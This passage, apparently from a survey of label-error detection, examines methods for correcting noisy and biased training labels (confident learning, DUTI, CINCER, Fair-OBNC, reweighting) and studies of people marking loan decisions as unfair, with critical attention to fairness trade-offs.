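Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. In the bank's records, this would mean that every reliable payer is equally likely to be recorded as a defaulter. Label bias breaks this assumption because reliable payers in group B are mislabeled more often than those in group A. If enough reliable payers in group B are mislabeled, and the features reveal who belongs to that group, the model learns to predict default for them. Its predictions then agree with the false labels, so confident learning doesn't flag them.

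Larson and Leach saw this happen with documents. The mistakes in their collection mostly run in one direction. Of the documents labeled as letters that they moved to another category, 84% were really memos. The best model on record agrees with 98.8% of the collection's labels, even though about 10.5% of them are wrong, so it must have learned most of the mistakes. A reviewer who checked only the 1.2% of documents where that model disagrees with the label would find at most about one in nine of the wrong labels.

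For example, the collection contains 494 pages with the notice "image not available", and 375 of them are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11 that had a different label. Software that relied on these classifiers would flag only those 11 pages and suggest relabeling them as advertisements.

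### Starting from a few trusted labels

A program needs evidence from outside the file to expose errors like these. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) gets this evidence from an expert who verifies a small number of extra examples. Its program, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained model get the verified examples right. The expert then checks the labels that DUTI flags.

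Trying every combination of changes is impossible, since even 340 loan records with two possible labels have 2³⁴⁰ combinations. DUTI therefore lets a label change by degrees, for example to 70% "repaid" and 30% "defaulted", and minimises the sum

error on the trusted examples + error on the changed training labels + γ × total amount of change.

The middle term keeps the new labels consistent, so that similar records get similar labels. The number γ sets the penalty for changing a label. DUTI starts with a γ large enough that only a few labels change, and halves it until it has flagged as many labels as the expert is willing to check. The labels that change at the largest γ are the most suspect.

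Zhang and his colleagues illustrate this with invented data about the graduates of Harry Potter's school. The Ministry of Magic should hire everyone with a good education, but its records show that it turned away well-educated graduates from non-magical families. DUTI can pick out the unjust rejections with just two trusted decisions from an expert, but the expert has to choose them well. Two correct decisions about graduates from old magical families would not reveal the bias, because the ministry treated that group fairly.

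The researchers also tested DUTI on a public set of 1,000 German loan applicants, in which earlier research had found a bias against people aged 25 or under. In place of an expert, they used a classifier trained on 620 older applicants and treated its decisions as the truth. They used it to produce trusted labels for 40 applicants, half of them young, and then searched for errors in the labels of the other 340, also half young. By this standard, 96 of the 340 labels were wrong, and DUTI found them with fewer false alarms than three competing methods.

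The ranking of the methods is believable, but the labels treated as true are not. If a young applicant really was a bad risk but the classifier for older people would have approved them, their correct label counts as an error. A second test, on income data, has the same problem, but worse. The label records whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the supposedly true labels come from a classifier trained only on men. A woman who earned less than that classifier predicts may well have been underpaid, but her label is still correct.

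DUTI did well in a cleaner test with handwritten digits. To imitate an annotator with poor eyesight, the researchers had a neural network label blurred copies of 400 images, and it got 133 wrong. DUTI used 160 trusted images, and its first 200 suggestions gave the right digit for more than half of the wrong labels.

DUTI can handle only a few thousand records because it retrains the model at every step of its search. That is far fewer than the 70,000 used for Taka and colleagues' loan classifier. Even when all the training labels are correct, a model can fail on a trusted example, perhaps because it is too simple or has seen too few similar cases. DUTI will still propose label changes, all of them wrong, so if the expert rejects the whole list, the team should look for a fault in the model.

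### Skeptical learning

A doubtful label is easier to settle while the person who supplied it is still available. In skeptical learning, a model predicts the label of each new example, and the system compares the prediction with the user's answer. If the model gives its prediction a much higher probability than the user's label, the system asks the user to reconsider. It then adds the user's final answer to the training set and updates the model.

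Researchers had mostly tested this with simulated users who always knew the truth and replied at once. Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025) tested it with students at the University of Trento in *Help the machine to help you*. An app on each student's phone collected sensor readings and asked "Where are you now?" every half hour. For the first week it accepted every answer as training data for the student's personal model. In the second and third weeks it also sent a batch of challenges at seven each evening, each asking whether the model's prediction for a certain time was correct. In the fourth week the students got only a daily list of the model's predictions and marked the wrong ones.

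Of the 77 students who installed the app, 58 sent both sensor data and answers, and the number sending sensor data fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last. On most days, students left more than half of the challenges unanswered. When they did answer, they kept their original label about 60% of the time, accepted the model's prediction 25% of the time, and gave a third answer about 15% of the time.

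That is a respectable rate of correction, but the corrections did not improve the model. Bontempelli and colleagues compared the system with a version that never challenged the students' labels, and on average the two had the same F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most cases of each category and raises few false alarms. The researchers attribute this to missing sensor data and to the students being fairly reliable already. They also suspect that some students, annoyed at being contradicted, rejected what the model predicted whether or not it was right.

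In the final week, 76% of the predictions counted as correct, which suggests that the app could have asked the students far fewer questions. This figure is probably too high, because the daily list had about 30 predictions and any that a student didn't bother to mark counted as correct.

### Showing the reason for a suspicion

Skeptical learning checks only new labels. Mistakes from the first week, when the system accepts every label, stay in the training set and can later make correct labels look suspicious. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2021) proposed a remedy called CINCER. When a new label looks doubtful, the system also shows the reviewer the old training example that contributes most to the doubt, and the reviewer can correct either one.

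Suppose a new loan record is labelled "defaulted", but the model gives "repaid" a probability of 0.85 and "defaulted" 0.15, a difference of 0.70. CINCER flags a label as suspicious if this difference reaches a set limit, which was 0.2 in the experiments. It then searches the old records labelled "repaid" for the best one to show a person. The new label probably needs correcting if the old one is right, but the suspicion may have been unfounded if the old one is wrong.

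The ideal choice is the old record whose removal would do most to make the new label look plausible. To find it directly, the system would have to retrain the model once without each old record, which takes too long. CINCER estimates the effect with influence functions, a technique for predicting how a model would change if one training example were missing. It shows the old record k with the highest score:

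score(k) = −g(new)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(k)

Here g is the gradient of the model's error on a record, which lists how fast that error grows as each parameter increases. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its parameters, and F⁻¹ is its inverse. The score is high when any change that improves the model's fit to the old record worsens its fit to the new one. The usual influence formula uses a different matrix, but Teso and colleagues found that formula unreliable for neural networks trained on noisy labels. They got their best practical results by calculating F for only the last layer of the network.

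Researchers tested CINCER on five datasets, including ones on incomes, tumours and handwritten digits, after corrupting 20% of the training labels at random. A simulated annotator answered every question correctly. CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more examples than two alternatives, one of which was skeptical learning without the old examples. It detected about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the others, and about 5% of its questions involved no wrong label. The resulting classifiers also had better F1 scores.

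Part of this advantage comes from how they counted questions. All the methods asked a similar number, but each of CINCER's questions covers two labels, so a real reviewer would have more to read. A bigger weakness is that the annotator in the experiments never errs, tires or ignores a question. In Trento, real people left most of the questions unanswered, and 60% of the answers they gave changed nothing. The planted errors were also random, whereas a systematic error affects whole groups of examples. Teso and colleagues suggest that showing several old examples at once might help with systematic errors, but they did not test this.

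### How much expert time can this save?

Medicine has some of the best evidence from real people, because experts there are expensive and their disagreements with beginners are easy to measure. Active label cleaning means using limited expert time on the labels where it will do the most good. According to *DALL* (2026), a paper on labelling tools, Bernhardt and colleagues ranked labels by how likely they were to be wrong and how difficult they would be to relabel. Other researchers give doubtful labels to a language model instead of a person.

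In *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with microscope images from 202 kidney patients. Five medical students had drawn boxes around deposits that help doctors diagnose kidney disease, and three senior pathologists supplied the correct boxes. The pathologists began by correcting 40 randomly chosen images. The software trained one model on all the pathologists' boxes and another only on deposits that the students had also found. It then compared both models' predictions with the students' boxes on the remaining images and sent the 40 images with the most serious disagreements to the pathologists. After four such rounds, the pathologists had corrected 200 of the 747 training images. On the other 547, the software corrected simple mistakes itself and referred the difficult ones to the pathologists.

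The score in the table is average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the deposits with fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

| Training labels | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Students only | 48.4 | 3.5% |
| Corrected, with the first 200 images chosen at random | 64.1 | 31.7% |
| Corrected, with the images chosen by the software | 67.2 | 26.7% |
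| Pathologists only | 70.1 | 100% |

The cleaned labels thus gave most of the benefit of the pathologists' labels and cost 73% less. This assumes a pathologist's work costs ten times as much as a student's, so the saving would be smaller where experts are cheaper. Most of the improvement came from involving the pathologists. Even with randomly chosen images, the score rose by almost 16 points, and letting the software choose them added another three and reduced the cost. Tan and colleagues repeated the test on a public set of blood cell images, this time with simulated mistakes. The score rose from 83.8 to 88.6, compared with 90.5 for perfect labels.

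Cleaner labels can also help more than additional data. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had a model label most of a collection of 328,000 photographs of data-centre hardware, and paid people to label a test set of nearly 10,000. A classifier trained on 5% of the machine-labelled data was right on 56.9% of the test photographs. With all the data it reached 64.3%, but the improvement levelled off after the first quarter of the data. The researchers conclude that they now need cleaner labels rather than more photographs. Accuracy measured against machine-made labels kept rising, because the classifier was still getting better at copying the labelling model's mistakes. A company that tests its classifier on the same flawed labels would therefore seem to be making steady progress.

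Correcting labels sometimes improves accuracy only slightly. When Larson and Leach retrained 13 document classifiers on their corrected collection, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. They had also removed duplicates and other defects, so the corrected labels account for only part of the gain.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) sends doubtful labels back to the annotator who supplied them, because a vote among several people would use up the budget. With the hardware photographs, annotators who saw the same image again about 200 tasks later chose the same category 84% of the time, while two different annotators agreed on only 74%. A second look by the same person will catch some slips, but an annotator who consistently misjudges one group of people will probably do so again.

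## Does correcting labels make a classifier fairer?

Cleaner labels usually make a classifier more accurate but don't always make it fairer. Most error-finding software flags labels that break a pattern, so it can miss prejudice that is consistent across the labels.

Random labelling errors tend to cancel out. If doctors sometimes draw tumour outlines too large and sometimes too small, a model trained on enough scans learns roughly the right outline. But if they always draw them too small for women, the model learns to do the same. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studies software that outlines objects in images, cites earlier evidence that models tolerate label noise but are sensitive to even modest label bias.

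### When the prejudice is the pattern

Suppose an employer has a file on 500 past applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and half of each group was qualified. Every label is right, except that a prejudiced manager marked 100 of group B's 250 qualified applicants as unqualified. The recorded features show who is qualified and who belongs to which group. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the file, gives group B's qualified applicants a 0.6 probability of "qualified", because 150 of the 250 have that label. The simplest error-finding rule flags every label that disagrees with the model's prediction, and here it flags only the 100 wrong labels.

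Now suppose the manager wrongly rejected 150 of the 250. The model gives all 250 a score of 0.4 and predicts "unqualified", so the rule flags the 100 correct labels. If a team changed those labels to "unqualified", nobody in group B would be labeled "qualified".

Confident learning, which compares each probability with the average for its category, avoids that failure but finds no wrong labels. The table shows the file with 150 wrong labels.

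| Applicants | Number | Label | Model's probability for that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 250 | qualified | 1.0 |
| Group A, unqualified | 250 | unqualified | 1.0 |
| Group B, qualified | 100 | qualified | 0.4 |
| Group B, qualified | 150 | unqualified (wrong) | 0.6 |
| Group B, unqualified | 250 | unqualified | 1.0 |

The threshold for "qualified" is (250 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.4) / 350, or about 0.83. For "unqualified" it is (500 × 1.0 + 150 × 0.6) / 650, or about 0.91. Group B's qualified applicants have probabilities of 0.4 for "qualified" and 0.6 for "unqualified". Both are below the thresholds, so the program flags none of these applicants. It also misses the errors with only 100 errors in the data, since the thresholds are then 0.85 and 0.90.

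An unprejudiced manager could have produced the same file. Perhaps only 100 of the 250 were qualified, and nothing in the recorded features separated them from the other 150. Every label would then be right, and no calculation on the file could distinguish this case from the prejudiced one. More generally, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) write in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* that label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone", because it is a mismatch between the labels and something the file does not contain.

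### Building in an assumption about the groups

Several methods get around this by assuming something about how the groups differ. In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) train a separate model and calculate separate thresholds for each group. In the example, group B's applicants with the label "qualified" have an average probability of 0.4, so 0.4 becomes the group's threshold. The 150 wrongly rejected applicants reach it, and the program deletes only their records. With real data, the probabilities would scatter around 0.4, and the program would delete only some of those records. If the manager was honest, however, the program deletes 150 correctly labeled records.

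The researchers tested this on 10,000 invented people, 30% of them in a minority. They switched 40% of the minority's deserved favourable labels to unfavourable, 20% of the majority's deserved unfavourable labels to favourable, and 5% of all other labels. Ordinary confident learning left the minority worse off than random deletion of records would have, partly because it deleted many of the minority's correct favourable labels. Separate models found far more of the errors in both groups.

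A second test used real posts about young adults and older people. Each label came from a single question about whether the post was hate speech. The researchers checked these labels against a more careful measure that combined eight aspects, such as humiliation and incitement to violence. Separate models found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, with about the same share of false alarms.

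Sengamedu and Pham, in *FAIRLABEL*, assume the opposite, that the same qualifications mean the same thing in every group. They train a model only on the majority, apply it to the minority's rejected applicants, and flip the label of anyone it would have accepted. On synthetic data, their corrections were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on everyone. But the same rule determined the true labels of both groups in that data, whereas Li and her co-authors had given their two groups very different patterns, so each method did well on data that matched its assumption. On real data, Sengamedu and Pham could check only whether the groups' rates of favourable outcomes moved closer together, and they call the problem "inherently ill-posed".

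Researchers disagree about who gets the wrong labels. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions in earlier papers. One assumed that prejudice affects only qualified people in the disadvantaged group, another that it only gives undeserved favourable labels to the privileged group, and a third that both happen equally often. Zhang, Li and colleagues also warn that people from a group with few records may get low probabilities even when their labels are correct, so the researchers lower the thresholds to keep such records.

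### Jiang and Nachum's biased labeller

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) gives the most complete mathematical treatment, and its method changes no labels. It assumes that every applicant has a fair label, which nobody sees, and that a biased labeller has overwritten it. Its central assumption is that the labeller tries to be accurate, so that among all possible sets of labels with a given amount of bias, the labeller's are the closest to the fair labels.

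They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Minimising it for a fixed amount of bias is a textbook problem, and the solution is

biased(y | x) ∝ true(y | x) × exp(−λ c(x, y)).

Here x stands for a person's features and y for a label. The function c(x, y) is that label's contribution to the chosen measure of unfairness, λ reflects the amount of bias, and ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying both sides by exp(λ c(x, y)) gives the true probabilities back. The researchers therefore give each training example the weight

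w(x, y) = exp(λ c(x, y)) / [exp(λ c(x, 0)) + exp(λ c(x, 1))]

and train on the biased labels. They prove that this is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a slightly different mix of applicants.

Under the formula for demographic parity, the labeller changes the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Suppose the labeller divides group B's odds by four. An applicant whose true chance of a favourable label is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, then gets one half the time. The correction gives group B's favourable labels a weight of 0.8 and its unfavourable labels a weight of 0.2. The weighted shares for this applicant are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which restores the odds of 4 to 1.

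Nobody knows the factor in advance, so the program searches for it. It trains a classifier with equal weights and compares the groups' approval rates. If one group's rate is too low, the program gives more weight to that group's favourable labels and retrains. It repeats this until the rates match.

In the best test of the method, the researchers took a large set of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A classifier trained on these labels was right on 88.2% of the test images. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from training on the true labels. But the researchers had set the target share of 2s in the predictions at 10%, a figure they took from the true labels.

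With data about people, bias in the recorded labels is an assumption. On a standard income dataset, reweighting cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in different communities, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. An error here is any prediction that disagrees with the recorded label. If the records are prejudiced, some of the added errors are actually corrections, but the experiment gives no way to tell how many.

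The method can fail if either half of the assumption is wrong. If a manager is prejudiced only against mothers, applying one factor to all women would compensate mothers too little and other women too much. The true labels may also not satisfy the chosen measure of fairness. In the example with 150 rejections, reweighting makes the classifier accept all 250 of the disputed applicants in group B, which equalises the approval rates at 50%. This is correct if the manager was prejudiced, but if the manager was honest, the employer has accepted 150 unqualified people.

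### Flipping labels near the boundary

"Massaging", an older method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, changes the labels themselves. A model ranks all the applicants by how likely they are to deserve a favourable label. The program then gives favourable labels to the highest-ranked rejected applicants in the disadvantaged group, and unfavourable labels to the same number of the lowest-ranked accepted applicants in the other group, until both groups have the same rate of favourable labels. It changes labels near the decision boundary, where the model's predictions are least certain, on the theory that prejudice is most likely to have affected those decisions.

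In the example with 150 wrong labels, group A has 250 applicants labelled "qualified" and group B has 100. Massaging promotes 75 people in group B and demotes 75 in group A, so each group ends up with 175. The promotions all correct real errors, but the demotions create 75 new ones, so the file still contains 150 wrong labels even though its demographic parity ratio is now a perfect 1.

Jiang and Nachum's weights avoid this problem because they leave the recorded labels unchanged. Jiang and Nachum also see a legal advantage, since a court might regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data. The two methods also differ in their assumptions, as massaging is based on the wrong labels being near the decision boundary and reweighting on the whole group having faced worse odds.

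### Six ways to correct noise

Methods designed to correct random label errors might also help with errors caused by prejudice. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) tested six of these methods on nine public datasets in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*. They treated the original labels as correct and added two kinds of bias. In one, they gave members of a chosen group the favourable label with a set probability. In the other, they also gave everyone else the unfavourable label with the same probability. They then corrected the biased labels with each method, trained a classifier on the corrected labels and compared it with classifiers trained on the original and the biased labels.

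Ordering-based noise correction (OBNC) restored more of the original labels than the other methods but barely improved fairness. OBNC trains a collection of models, has them vote on every record and changes the labels that are outvoted by the widest margins. It probably did little for fairness because those votes mostly expose isolated mistakes, whereas the models learn the prejudice in the labels and reproduce it in their votes.

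Clustering-based correction, which gives each record the label common among similar records, reduced discrimination the most, even when the researchers had corrupted many labels. It also made the classifier noticeably less accurate. The researchers point out that a classifier with a high rate of false approvals in both groups counts as fair on their main measure. A hybrid method, which relabels a doubtful record only if two very different models agree on the new label, gave the best compromise between fairness and accuracy.

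This was a careful comparison, but most of the datasets were about subjects unrelated to discrimination, such as phishing websites and online advertisements, and the researchers picked the "protected" feature arbitrarily. The researchers also tried correcting the test labels with the same method they had used on the training labels. For three of the six methods, this made the classifier look more accurate than it was on the original labels.

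### Fair-OBNC

Some of the same researchers then added a fairness rule to the method that had restored the most labels (*Fair-OBNC*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024). The models vote without using the protected attribute. The program changes a label only if that brings the group's share of positive labels closer to the overall share, and it stops when the groups are similar enough.

They used a dataset of bank account applications, about 1% of which were fraudulent. First they shuffled the applicants' ages, so that age had no connection with fraud or any other feature. Then they falsely labelled up to 20% of the honest applicants aged 50 or over as fraudsters. The table shows the results at 20%. The first row follows from the experiment's design, since the two age groups were about the same size.

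| Method | Honest applicants of 50 or over labelled as fraudsters | Honest applicants under 50 labelled as fraudsters | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20% | 0% | about 90% |
| OBNC | 16.9% | 19.0% | 81.3% |
| Massaging | 10.2% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| Fair-OBNC | 11.3% | 3.8% | 92.4% |

As in the invented example, massaging cleared half of the falsely accused older applicants and falsely accused about as many younger ones. OBNC increased the number of wrong labels. Only Fair-OBNC reduced the number, and only by about a quarter.

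Classifiers trained on labels corrected by Fair-OBNC had a demographic parity ratio 150% higher, on average, than those trained on the biased labels, but caught slightly less fraud. Training on massaged labels instead reduced the ratio to zero, because the 1% of applicants with the highest scores, whom the bank was to investigate, were all under 50. A method that keeps the original labels but changes how many examples of each kind are in the training set was about as fair as Fair-OBNC.

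Shuffling the ages made the task unusually easy. No other feature revealed an applicant's age, so hiding the age column was enough to stop the models from learning the prejudice. Real records contain many proxies for traits like age, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may fail on such data.

### Results from 2025

Newer methods target the fairness measure more directly. In *GFLC*, Sulaiman and Roy (2025) link similar applicants in a network, then choose which labels to change based on those links, the model's confidence, and a reward for demographic parity. They report a better balance between accuracy and parity than Fair-OBNC achieves on the same data, especially when many labels are wrong.

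Thandri and Pradhan (2025), in *Label Flipping for Group Fairness*, estimate how much flipping each training label would reduce the gap in approval rates, and flip the most effective ones first. On most of their datasets, which covered subjects such as credit, income and police stops, they closed the gap by flipping fewer than 5% of the labels. Flipping the labels the model was least certain about did not reliably help.

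Thandri and Pradhan describe the labels they flipped as potentially mislabelled, but they chose them for their effect on the gap and had no independent check that they were wrong. When they kept flipping, the classifier began to favour the other group. Flipping labels at random also closed the gap once about half had changed, because the labels then carried no information about the people they were assigned to. A closed gap is therefore weak evidence that the changed labels were wrong.

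### When cleaning makes matters worse

In most of these experiments, researchers added the errors themselves. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues studied the errors already present in five real datasets on income, credit and heart disease. They trained and tested more than 26,000 models, using common methods for filling in missing values, replacing extreme values and correcting labels. Overall, the cleaning was more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it.

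To correct labels, Guha and her colleagues used software based on confident learning and flipped every label it flagged. Accuracy improved in most cases. Equal opportunity usually improved too, meaning that qualified people in the two groups had more similar chances of approval. But predictive parity, which is whether approved applicants in both groups are equally likely to be good risks, usually got worse. They note that a borrower cares more about equal opportunity and a bank more about predictive parity. Both fairness effects were stronger when they compared people privileged in two ways, such as white men, with people disadvantaged in both.

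Nobody knows which of the flipped labels had been wrong, because the datasets have no verified version and the records are anonymous, so researchers can't ask the people they describe. The study is strong evidence that routine cleaning changes who benefits from a model, but it can't show whether the change was justified.

Biased labels can also make a model appear to improve when it is getting worse. Li and colleagues (2022) used 1,471 tweets, some of them in African American English, which annotators often mistake for offensive language. About ten people had labelled each tweet. To create a worst case, the researchers kept only the label from the person most biased against the dialect. As they trained a classifier on more of these labels, the accuracy gap between the dialects shrank towards zero when measured against the biased labels, but grew when measured against labels from people who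 had been told to consider the context.

Measured against the biased labels, the classifier appeared more accurate for African American English. A program that automatically collects more examples from the worse-served group would have chosen the wrong group. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) warn that biased labels can also hide unfairness in health care.

### Sending the predictions back to the annotators

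A team can ask annotators to reconsider their labels instead of letting software decide which ones are prejudiced. *Improving Ethical Outcomes with Machine-in-the-Loop* (Biswas, Verma and Barber, 2021) proposes using a biased model to show the people who labelled its training data their own biases. The researchers' online platform, LivedX, awards students credentials for skills they describe in short essays. Three annotators from different ethnic backgrounds discussed each of the 2,974 essays and agreed on its labels, and the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict those labels.

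The classifier assigned the credential "working with others" to white students at a rate of 0.105 and to Black students at a rate of 0.037. The researchers sent the annotators every credential with a gap of at least 0.05 and asked them to reread the essays, one demographic group at a time. The annotators noticed that Black students tended to describe teamwork in passive terms and white students in active ones. After the annotators revised the labels and the researchers retrained the model, the rate for Black students doubled to 0.074 and the gap shrank by more than half.

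The explanation is plausible, and no error-finding program would have supplied it. But the evidence comes from one credential after one round of review. About five of the 39 broader credentials had gaps that large, and two of the five favoured Black students, but the paper gives no results for the other four. The annotators knew which group they were rereading and which way the gap ran, so they might have awarded more credentials whether or not the essays deserved them. No independent reader judged the revised labels. A better test would mix the disputed essays with others and give them all to new annotators, with the students' race hidden. It should also include a team that sees only the average labels for each group, since that might reveal the same gap without a model.

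### Evidence from outside the file

The annotators at LivedX at least went back to the essays. Methods that use only the recorded labels have to replace that kind of evidence with an assumption, and the most impressive results come from experiments in which the researchers already knew the correct labels. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled 20% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s. They then calculated which training images had contributed most to the model's mistakes on test images. At one cut-off, this method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. But the test images had correct labels, so the model's mistakes helped identify the wrong training labels. An employer whose test records contain the same prejudice as its training records can't rely on the model's mistakes in this way.

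A small amount of outside evidence can show whether to look for more mistakes and in which direction. In the example with 150 wrong labels, 400 people in group B have the label "unqualified". If the employer picks 20 of them at random and reassesses them reliably, it should find seven or eight mistakes, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 10,000. If the manager was honest, the employer will find none.

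Such a check can be hard to do. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and *Fair-OBNC* warns that many organisations record the decision as if it were the outcome. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it normally rejects and accept some losses.

The right way to check labels also depends on what went wrong. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones, according to the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues. A blood test can correct labels based on those readings. If a hospital uses spending to represent medical need, the bias would remain even if reviewers confirmed that every figure was accurate, so the hospital has to measure something else. Whether a tweet is offensive or an essay shows teamwork is a matter of judgement,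 so the standard has to come from other people, and they may disagree.

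## What happens when people mark decisions as unfair, and whose view prevails?

Taka and colleagues ran two studies in which members of the public marked which of a classifier's loan decisions they considered unfair. In the first, their marks made the classifier slightly fairer by two common measures. In the second, people could watch the fairness measures change as they worked, but the model that combined everyone's marks treated age groups less equally than before.

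### Marks from 58 people

For the first study, the researchers recruited 58 people with no background in AI and gave each of them 20 minutes to browse 1,000 applications. Participants could see how the classifier had decided each application, mark the decision as fair or unfair, and change the weight on any feature. They could not see the effect of their feedback, because the researchers retrained the model only afterwards.

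The researchers added each marked application to the 70,000 original training records. They labeled it with the classifier's decision if someone had called that decision fair, and with the opposite outcome if someone had called it unfair. They gave the added records extra weight so that the added and original sets contributed equally to training.

This procedure mixes repayment records with users' judgments about fairness. The original labels show whether clients had trouble paying, but the researchers had no such records for the 1,000 applicants. When a user objects to a rejection, the training program treats the applicant as a reliable payer, though the user may only have meant that the bank had a bad reason for saying no.

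The researchers tried three versions. One used all the marks, one used only the "unfair" marks, and one also used the feature weights that people had suggested.

| | Before | All marks | Only "unfair" marks | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.59% | 66.11% | 64.95% | 65.53% |
| Demographic parity ratio: gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Demographic parity ratio: marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
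| Demographic parity ratio: age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity difference: gender | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Equal opportunity difference: marital status | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Equal opportunity difference: age | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

On average, the parity ratio improved by 2.02% and the equal opportunity difference by 7.01%. These percentages are relative to the starting values, so the absolute changes are small, and every parity ratio stayed below the usual threshold for passing, 0.8. When only the "unfair" marks were used, the gender gap in predictive parity grew by 59%, which was also a small absolute change, from 0.02 to 0.03.

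The researchers also trained a separate model for each user. More than half of the users raised the parity ratio for gender, but about a quarter lowered it, and most of that quarter lowered it for other traits too. A user's own age, gender and ethnicity did not predict who would do this.

### Marks from 66 people who could see the measures

In the second study, Taka and colleagues trained a new classifier on 10,000 records and showed 66 people its decisions on 100 applications. Whenever a user marked a decision as unfair or changed a weight, the program retrained that user's copy of the model and updated the accuracy, parity ratio and average odds difference on the screen. Users could undo their last change if they disliked the effect. Afterwards, the researchers combined all the feedback in one model.

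| | Before | Pooled, marks only | Pooled, marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Demographic parity ratio: gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Demographic parity ratio: marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Demographic parity ratio: age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Average odds difference: gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Average odds difference: marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
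| Average odds difference: age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The marks alone helped with marital status but lowered the parity ratio for age by 7.5%. With the weights included, it fell by 22.9%. The ratio for gender stayed above 0.8, as the researchers write, but only in the version without weights.

The typical user's own copy treated age groups more equally by one on-screen measure and less equally by the other. The average odds difference for age shrank by 5.1% with marks alone and by 6.8% with weights, but the parity ratio for age fell by 6.9% and 5.6%, respectively. The pooled model was worse on both measures.

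### Why the pooled marks did harm

The second classifier had different training records and started out fairer, so comparing the two studies does not give good evidence that showing people the measures backfired. Users also saw the measures only for the private copies they steered, not for the pooled model. A change that helped a private copy could harm the pooled model once the researchers combined it with the feedback of 65 other people.

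Repeated cases made this worse. Everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many users marked the same ones. If 20 users object to the same loan to a 25-year-old, each private copy gains one rejected young applicant, but the pooled file gains 20, which the training program treats as 20 different people who failed to repay. Users in the second study also had no way to mark a decision as fair, so if the other 46 thought the loan was reasonable, their opinion had no effect on the model.

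Of the 66 users, 17 complained about too much information and too little time, and 21 found the screen complex and at times confusing. More than half said they judged fairness partly by looking through applications and following their intuition. The researchers now recommend allowing at least an hour for the task.

The users also disagreed about what fairness is. Before they started, 31 chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them. The researchers link this to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision stay the same if only the applicant's gender, age or marital status were different. Another 25 wanted protected groups not to be disproportionately disadvantaged, and nine wanted similar people to get similar treatment. The two measures on the screen matched only the second view. Someone who holds the first may see nothing wrong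 with unequal approval rates if the groups have unequal incomes. When the researchers tested the pooled models for counterfactual fairness, the scores changed by less than 2% in either direction.

Much of the feedback was about unprotected attributes. In the first study, 49 people changed feature weights, and 39 of them changed the weight on car ownership, cutting it by an average of 63%. Only 28 changed the weight on gender, which they cut by 73%. Those who adjusted income roughly quadrupled its weight. But people who adjusted age raised its weight by an average of 63%, and those who adjusted marital status raised its weight by an average of 134%. Many users apparently thought a fair bank should give more weight to these protected traits.

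In Taka and colleagues' study, people's marks changed the model, but the direction of the change depended on how the researchers combined the marks and which measure they checked. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that marking decisions and changing weights "seems to work".

### Changing the weights by hand

Nakao and colleagues had earlier reported a more encouraging result from 388 users. Their classifier used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so users could see the weights and drag them. The researchers trained it on decisions from a real lender. The lender's own decisions were fairly even, with a parity ratio of 0.854 between foreigners and citizens, but the trained model's were less even, with a ratio of 0.718.

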